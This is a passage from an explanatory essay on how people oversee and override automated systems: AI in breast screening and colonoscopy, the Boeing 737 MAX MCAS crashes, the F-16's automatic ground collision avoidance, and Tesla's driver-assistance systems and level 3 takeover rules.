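| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, screening found 29% more cancers per thousand women, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms hardly changed.

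The result on interval cancers is less certain than the 12% reduction reported by Telegraph India suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test. The trial makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening is much worse than two radiologists, but it does not establish that it leads to fewer interval cancers.

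Screening found 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of this gap. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them only led to unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100.

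The trial also has direct evidence that radiologists overrode the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose images it had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had recalled every flagged woman, hundreds more would have had further tests, most of them probably unnecessarily.

### Why a strong bias and a good result can both be real

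Dratsch's and Taib's experiments measured what radiologists do when the software is wrong. MASAI measured the total effect over all images, and the software gave bad advice on very few of them. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 60 of them have cancer. Software that finds 90% of the cancers misses 6, so a radiologist who reads all the images would see a cancer the software missed about once in every 1,667 images. In Taib's test set, the software had missed a cancer in almost one image in four.

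If Taib's percentages held for the six cancers the software missed, a radiologist would find about four of them working alone but only about two with the software. She would still find more cancers overall if the software's marks helped her find at least three more of the other 54. This estimate is crude because it borrows laboratory figures, but it shows that automation bias can be severe for the cancers the software misses and still have little effect on the total. Some women would be harmed and different women helped, however, and nobody can identify either group from the trial's totals.

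MASAI's designers also tried to make use of the software's influence on radiologists. They let radiologists see the score to create what they call a "beneficial bias", making them more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more suspicious of images with high ones. This should help whenever the score is right. But a cancer that gets a low score is more likely to be missed, because only one radiologist reads the images and that radiologist has just seen a reassuring score. The trial's interval cancers include any such cases, so the trade-off was acceptable overall with this software and these women. A hospital with different equipment or patients can't assume the same. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI product in one part of Sweden, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience.

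Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

The bias is harder to unlearn because misses are rare. In the example above, a radiologist who reads 5,000 images a year would encounter about three missed cancers, and she might hear of them only when the women fell ill, if at all. In her daily work, the software would seem to be right. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, as pointing out that people miss more cancers as cancers become rarer among the images they read. Cancers are rarest among the low-scoring images.

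Doctors can also override AI too often. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres to test AI in place of the second radiologist. A doctor made the final decision in cases that needed arbitration. The arbitrators dismissed many of the software's false alarms, which improved specificity, but they also dismissed some correct alarms, for women whose cancer was found between screenings or at the next round. A hospital that only urges its doctors to be more sceptical of the software will probably see more correct alarms dismissed.

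Some researchers have tested a higher level of automation, in which no doctor reads low-risk images. In a trial in *Nature Medicine* (2026), summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per thousand women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had planned to accept. Removing the radiologist eliminates automation bias on these images, but it also means nobody can correct the software's errors.

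### What doctors can still do without it

Automation bias affects a single reading, but doctors who use software for months may also suffer the loss of practice that Bainbridge predicted, which becomes a problem when they have to work without the software. The best-known medical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

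*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using it regularly. The share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the medical news service HMP Global Learning Network, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at every centre, though The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly.

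This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed in that time might explain the fall. Workload is an obvious candidate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and doctors in a hurry may find less. The analysis adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but not for the doctors' workload.

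The study also cannot show whether doctors lost the skill of recognising polyps or the habit of looking for them. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may still recognise one well, but search less actively while waiting for the box. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose a milder interpretation that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is missing or misleading. That principle is reasonable, but the doctors in this study found fewer adenomas once the AI was off, so whatever else they were attending to did not make up for it.

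Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also warned that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, the control groups in AI trials may do worse too, making the AI look better than it is.

MASAI is open to this objection because the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. AI-supported screening was finding 20% more cancers than the control group after the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learnt to work with the software and had come to trust it more. The gap would also have widened if they had become worse at reading without it. There is no evidence that this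 happened, and the shift may be partly chance. Comparing the control group's early and late results with those of radiologists who never used AI would help show whether the radiologists' unaided reading had declined.

### Remedies, and how well they hold up

The simplest remedy is to have doctors judge the image before they see the AI's answer. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this the cheapest protection available. It addresses the right problem, since a radiologist who has already searched the whole breast cannot skip an area because the AI left it unmarked. The MASAI trial applied the remedy only partly, because it hid the AI's marks at first but not its score. The trial's good results are consistent with the remedy working but don't prove that it does, because no group saw the marks immediately.

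Radiologists can still be swayed by the AI even when they judge a mammogram first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may not have looked at the images again. A busy radiologist might also rush the first reading because she knows the AI will mark the image afterward. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that researchers are now testing whether AI information should appear at once or only on request.

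According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each AI output is. This can help with false alarms, as the low scores on the normal mammogram in the NHS test perhaps did. But users have to understand the number. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, and the MASAI figures support this. The software gave 3,800 images the top score of 10. Even if these had included all 420 cancers in the AI group, counting those that surfaced later, only about one in nine of these women would have had cancer. When the AI misses a cancer, showing a number can do harm, because a very low score stops people from looking further.

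Explanations have the same weakness. In imaging, they are usually coloured maps of the areas that most influenced the output. Pesapane points out that such a map shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing. The case for explanations is stronger where doctors trust the software too little. The arbitrators in the NHS study might have kept some of the correct alarms if they could have seen the reasons for them, and its authors call for better explanations. However, when the software finds nothing in an image, it has no finding to explain.

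Training that only warns clinicians about unreliable AI seems to achieve little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Practice is more promising than instruction, and Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. This would at least reveal a decline like the one in the colonoscopy study, though nobody has yet shown that it prevents one.

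Manufacturers could also change the software. Taib and colleagues want it to miss fewer cancers, even if it raises more false alarms, because readers seem able to dismiss those. They also want the number of marks not to rise, since readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over images with none. Any given product can miss fewer cancers only by marking more, so meeting both goals would require a more accurate product.

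Hospitals have to check whether their chosen arrangement works. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in an editorial that Hall quotes, recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of images from the hospital's own population, because an update to the software or the mammography machine can change the AI's accuracy without anybody noticing. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a line whenever they disagree with the AI. Both are worth doing, but Clauser's test covers only the software, not the doctor, and a log of disagreements leaves out mistakes that the software and the radiologist both make, such as missing the same tumour.

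About three missed cancers per radiologist per year are too few for ordinary work to show how often this happens to any one radiologist. Taib's team used a separate test set with many such misses, but radiologists who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. A hospital could instead mix old images of cancers that the software missed into the normal workload without identifying them. It would have to keep these images out of real patients' records and use few enough that radiologists do not start expecting them.

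## The Boeing 737 MAX and an override that pilots could not use in time

Radiologists can overrule software by typing a different answer, but the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had to counteract software that kept lowering the aircraft's nose. This happened in October 2018 and March 2019, while the aircraft were close to the ground and several warnings were active. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

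The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It was not AI, because it followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, and it automated only one function in an aircraft that the pilots otherwise controlled. But few attempts to override a machine are so well documented, because the flight recorders captured the pilots' attempts almost second by second.

### What MCAS did and what pilots knew

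The angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the air is called the angle of attack. If it is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack they tend to push the nose up further. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) were retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds after they released the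 switches.

The US aviation regulator also pointed out in its review of the aircraft that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position (FAA, 2020). Several commands could therefore add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

Before the first crash, neither the flight manual nor pilot training mentioned MCAS. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* reports that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. Pilots could see a wheel turn beside them whenever the stabiliser moved, but another automatic system also moved the stabiliser in normal manual flight, so a turning wheel did not prove that anything was wrong.

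Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS fault as a "runaway stabiliser", an older problem with a memorised procedure. They would hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the automatic throttle, set two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The procedure would work whatever the cause, so Boeing had some reason to think that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS. But its safety case described a runaway as continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots corrected it.

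### The Lion Air flights

The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Mechanics had just installed a replacement sensor that read about 20° higher than the other one. The FAA notes that it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's.

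After several MCAS activations, the captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cut-out switches to turn off its motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. The news site ThePrint reports that the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS.

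After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing readings and a warning light, but not the shaking column or his use of the cut-out switches. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped the mechanics, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The next crew took off on 29 October 2018 with the same fault, not knowing how the previous crew had dealt with it.

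The pilots soon asked the air traffic controller how high they were. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose. They raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating, though they had no way of knowing why. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

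### The Ethiopian Airlines flight

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots about the danger of repeated nose-down movements. If these occurred, pilots were to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines added this to its flight manual, so its pilots had instructions that the Lion Air pilots never received.

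The timeline below comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Time zero is when the left sensor failed, just after take-off on 10 March 2019. A lower stabiliser position pushes the nose down more.

| Minutes and seconds | What happened | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor jumps to 74.5° while the right one shows about 15°; the captain's column starts to shake | about 5.6 |
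| 0:39 | The captain engages the autopilot at the third attempt; it disconnects 32 seconds later | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | The flaps are in, and MCAS lowers the nose for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | The captain raises the nose with the electric switches for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again; the captain stops it early and corrects for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | The crew most likely set the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
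| 3:03 | The first officer asks to try the hand wheel; 9 seconds later he says it is not working | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | With the motor reconnected, the crew make two short electric corrections | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | The recordings end | |

The first officer, who had only 361 hours of flying experience, twice suggested the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed. They chose the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. Five seconds later, MCAS issued another command, but the stabiliser did not move.

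But the switches left most of the nose-down trim from the first activation in place. The captain's two-second correction had undone only 0.2 of those 2.5 units, although his nine-second correction had undone the second activation. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds, about 43 kilograms, to keep the aircraft from diving.

Setting the cut-out switches also stopped the pilots from using the electric motor, so they had only the hand wheel. The wheel moves the stabiliser through cables, without power, and is harder to turn when the air presses harder on the tail, as it does at high speed and when pilots pull hard on the column. This is probably why the first officer could not move it. The aircraft was already flying faster than its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

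Reducing engine power would have helped, but power stayed near the take-off setting for most of the flight. The automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands because of the conflicting speed readings, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. The runaway stabiliser procedure includes disengaging the automatic throttle, so the pilots could have reduced power themselves. Both pilots called out the speed, but the captain was getting a warning that the aircraft was flying too fast while his control column was still shaking to warn that it was close to stalling.

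The hand wheel was useless, so the crew reconnected the motor, contrary to the FAA's instruction. This let them use the electric switches again, but they pressed them only briefly. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS activated for the last time, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The pilots therefore had to override MCAS well before the aircraft was about to hit the ground. They had to return the stabiliser to a manageable position while they could still use the motor, or slow down enough to turn the wheel by hand. They stopped MCAS three minutes before impact, but by then they had lost the easiest way to recover.

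Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report names only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, and American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors to the Lion Air crash. These included maintenance and pilot errors as well as Boeing's design (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The pilots made mistakes, but a safety assessment should have allowed for such mistakes.

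### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's assessment considered a faulty activation of MCAS but assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it without unusual skill or strength, act immediately to reduce the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB traced the assumptions to FAA rules and guidance.

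FAA guidance quoted by the NTSB calls for "immediate action" but doesn't specify a time in seconds. ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The earlier Lion Air crew took 55 times as long as those four seconds to stop MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew took more than nine times as long. This comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because the four seconds may have covered only a first reaction, such as pulling on the column. The Ethiopian captain was already pulling with about 90 pounds of force by the end of the first activation, but pulling could not stop MCAS from activating again.

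Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement in the accidents. The pilots in the test saw the wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Their column did not shake, and they received no alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. They faced one fairly clear problem, whereas the crews in the accidents first had to work out which of several problems mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

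Boeing also treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each activation before the next. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), which quotes an international review of the certification, adds that Boeing assumed the stabiliser would move at most 0.6 units. The first activation on the Ethiopian flight moved it 2.5 units. The NTSB's account is more favourable to Boeing on this point, reporting that after Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing kept the rating.

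Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed other manufacturers to use them too. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA require every manufacturer of US-certified airliners to consider all the alerts that a failure can produce. It also asked for validated methods of testing those assumptions, and for systems that show pilots what to do first. Otherwise, a product's safety case could rest on reactions that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

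### What Boeing changed

The MAX did not carry passengers again for about 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA approved changes to the aircraft, its maintenance and its pilot training. They address different parts of the failure:

| Change | What it improves |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate because of one faulty sensor | Prevention: pilots have no false activation to counter |
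| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high | Time: pilots no longer have to beat a repeating five-second timer |
| MCAS stops before the stabiliser has moved too far | Authority: pilots can still control the nose by pulling on the column |
| A monitor detects and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands from the flight computers | Time: safety does not depend on how fast pilots react |
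| The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every MAX | Seeing the fault |
| Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training | Seeing the fault and choosing a response sooner |
| Extra checks after sensor repairs, and a sensor test before each aircraft returns to service | Prevention |

The alert for disagreeing sensors is probably the least useful of these during a flight. It identifies the underlying fault, but it adds another message when pilots already have too many. It might have been more useful on the ground, where it could have helped Lion Air's mechanics find the faulty sensor.

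The more important change is the FAA's new requirement for the stabiliser system that safe flight after any foreseeable failure must not depend on how promptly the crew performs an emergency procedure. In terms of the time inequality for interventions, the FAA gave pilots more time instead of expecting them to act faster. Better training may still help, but the aircraft no longer relies on every crew doing in four seconds what took one crew 220 seconds.

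### When overruling the pilot saves lives

Despite the MCAS crashes, software should sometimes overrule a pilot. The best example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the American F-16 fighter, which takes control and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to working aircraft hitting the ground. This can happen when a pilot is disoriented, or loses consciousness in a tight turn because blood drains from the brain. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two fatal F-16 crashes in late 2014, just as the Air Force was starting to install the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), in which both pilots had become disoriented.

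The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Popular Science describes two of these pilots, who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. Both would probably have died without the software, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alarm.

The laboratory helped develop Auto GCAS, and its count of saves doesn't include needless pull-ups or crashes the system failed to prevent. The test results are reassuring, though, as Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. Even if those tests were representative of real flights, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about one in 560 pull-ups.

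According to Defence Blog, Auto GCAS works without any action by the pilot, but the pilot can override it. The rescue therefore does not depend on the pilot's reaction.

### What override must remain

A mistake by Auto GCAS is usually less dangerous than one by MCAS because a needless pull-up normally takes the F-16 away from the ground, while a needless MCAS activation soon after take-off pushed an airliner towards it. A needless pull-up still spoils a manoeuvre and could be dangerous near other aircraft.

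A machine may reasonably overrule a person who cannot act in time, provided that doing nothing would probably be worse than a mistaken intervention. The machine also needs good enough evidence to keep such mistakes rare. The original MCAS lacked that evidence because it relied on one sensor even though the aircraft had two. It also pushed the nose down while the pilots were conscious and trying to pull it up. The case for Auto GCAS is stronger, especially when the pilot is unconscious.

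The 737 MAX pilots had two ways to override MCAS, and both were inadequate. The electric trim switches worked at once and required no diagnosis, but MCAS could activate again five seconds later. The cut-out switches stopped MCAS permanently, but pilots had to recognise the problem before using them, and they also disabled the motor pilots needed to undo what MCAS had done. A person should be able to stop such a system on suspicion alone, keep it stopped, and still reverse its effects.

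A switch that disabled only MCAS would have met these conditions. It might have saved the Ethiopian flight, but only if the captain had kept correcting the stabiliser afterwards. At the rate of his longer correction, he would have needed roughly another ten seconds to undo the first activation.

If an override is easy to use, a disoriented F-16 pilot who feels sure that he is climbing could cancel the pull-up that would have saved him. Requiring him to diagnose a fault first would be worse, because he would have no time to do it if the software had made a mistake. An override that he is unlikely to trigger by accident seems a reasonable compromise, even though it can't protect a pilot who is confidently wrong.

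## Cars whose drivers must watch or take over

Car buyers can switch on software that steers, accelerates and brakes for them without the simulator training for emergencies or the colleague in the cockpit that airline pilots have. They must then supervise the software or be ready to take over from it. Their duty depends on the car's level of driving automation, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) numbers from 0 to 5. At levels 2 and 3, software does most of the moment-to-moment driving but still needs a driver.

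At level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road and corrects the car without waiting for a warning. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the driver's duty as "You drive, you monitor". At level 3, conditional driving automation, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway. The driver may look away but must be available to take over when the system alerts them.

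SAE assigns these roles according to the design of the system, so a driver who ignores the road still has the driver's role. A car's level therefore indicates what its driver should be doing but is no evidence that the driver does it. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), sleeping is commonly regarded as unacceptable at both levels, including level 3.

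### What long watching does to attention

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and one in four in the second, though the jumps were no harder to see.

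In cars, too, people turn their attention to other things when automation does more of the work. Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled the driving research in a 2014 review. On a scale of 0 to 100, drivers rated their mental workload at 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which regulates only speed, and 22.7 with highly automated driving. They used the spare capacity for other tasks. Compared with manual driving, they completed 12% more tasks on an in-car screen with adaptive cruise control and 161% more with highly automated driving.

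The same review found that drivers noticed more of their surroundings with automation than without it if researchers had told or motivated them to look for objects, but less if they were busy with other tasks. Automation frees attention that drivers may give to something else, so a level 2 system has to keep drawing it back to the road. A driver who looks up from her phone may see the lorry ahead at once, but she needs several glances to work out whether the van beside her is about to pull out.

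### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's distraction and overreliance. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

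The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA can force a recall. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, which investigators examined for a pattern. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal.

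NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the time for which the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Most of these drivers had enough time to decide and act, but that time passed before they noticed anything. The sample omits every driver who looked up and braked in time, so it cannot show how common such lapses are among Autopilot users.

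These drivers had also satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which at the time relied heavily on force on the steering wheel. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 earlier crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. It is easy to detect hands on the wheel, but a driver can rest them there while looking at a phone.

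Another 111 crashes began when the driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds. Overriding the system this way transfers control to the driver in the ISO/IEC sense, but these drivers did not know they had done it.

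Other manufacturers' systems handled manual steering better than Tesla's Autopilot. They paused lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with software that people could use with few restrictions. It also objected to the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control.

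In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all of its US fleet, to change these controls through a software update. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The update made warnings more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, added checks, and let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

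Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes that prompted concern and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Optional supervision of drivers is weak because the drivers who most need it are probably the ones who find it most annoying.

### Full Self-Driving since the recall

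Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. It is still a level 2 system, so the driver must watch it just as closely, even though the need to do so is less often apparent. FSD was widely used at the end of 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports 1.7 million paying customers and approval in at least twelve EU countries, where Tesla calls it Tesla Assisted Driving.

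NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes with FSD. In March 2026 it upgraded another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD detects when glare, dust or other obstructions obscure the view of its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver. Such a warning matters a great deal at level 2 because a driver who can see fog still can't tell how badly it affects the software.

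On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends cautions that his statement is the main evidence so far. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes from partly redacted federal filings. In such filings, "engaged" means that someone reported the system was on, which doesn't show that it caused the crash.

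Since 2024 Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes. This is an improvement on sensing hands on the wheel, but according to Digital Trends, the owner's manual warns that the camera monitoring does not work in poor light, when something covers the lens, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. A member of Congress has cited 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers, which show that the checks can fail but not how often they do.

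Version 15 of FSD began to reach customers in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), its driver monitoring will work more often with hats and sunglasses, but will also have "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles", which drivers choose when they want the car to drive faster. A car covers more road during a two-second glance at higher speed, so if the strictness varies at all, it ought to be greater in the faster profiles.

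### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's defence is that people crash less with FSD than without it. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's figures for North America over 12 months, published in October 2026:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, active safety features on | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,164 |

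Tesla uses these figures to claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human, but its advantage over manually driven Teslas is about threefold. That comparison isolates FSD better, because people driving Teslas by hand already travel about three times as far between major collisions as the average driver. Their cars may be newer, with automatic braking, and the owners and roads may differ too.

A threefold advantage would still save many lives if FSD caused it. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they tend to use it on easy roads and drive themselves through roadworks and snow, a larger share of the manual miles will be dangerous. A convincing comparison would match roads, weather and drivers, and someone outside Tesla would check it. Nobody has independently audited the published figures.

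Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. This is sensible because it catches most cases in which the software disengages or the driver takes over at the last moment. The count may still omit some crashes. NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that Tesla did not learn of every crash, even severe ones, because a car may have no mobile signal or may lose its antenna in the collision.

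NHTSA's findings don't refute Tesla's figures either, since a crash rate can't be calculated from a collection of crashes alone. They could both be right, much as software in breast screening can help overall while making certain mistakes harder to catch. But Tesla's figures cannot support less supervision, because they describe the software together with a supervising driver and so reflect every collision that the driver prevented.

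Tesla claims that version 15 improves the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold, but defines neither the term nor the baseline. Suppose a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year used to face one critical intervention every 2,000 miles, or six a year. After a 25-fold improvement, she would face one every 50,000 miles, or about one every four years. The car would be much safer on most days, but she would have had little practice at intervening when she needed to, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

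### Ten seconds at level 3

At Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road, so the car must detect when it needs the driver to take over and issue a request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation binds only the countries that apply it, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

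When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The table shows what happens after a demand at 130 km/h (36.1 metres a second), assuming that the car keeps its speed until it starts braking to a stop. The last row is calculated from the regulation's normal braking limit of 4 metres per second squared.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
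|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over, suspends films and games on its screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the request | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

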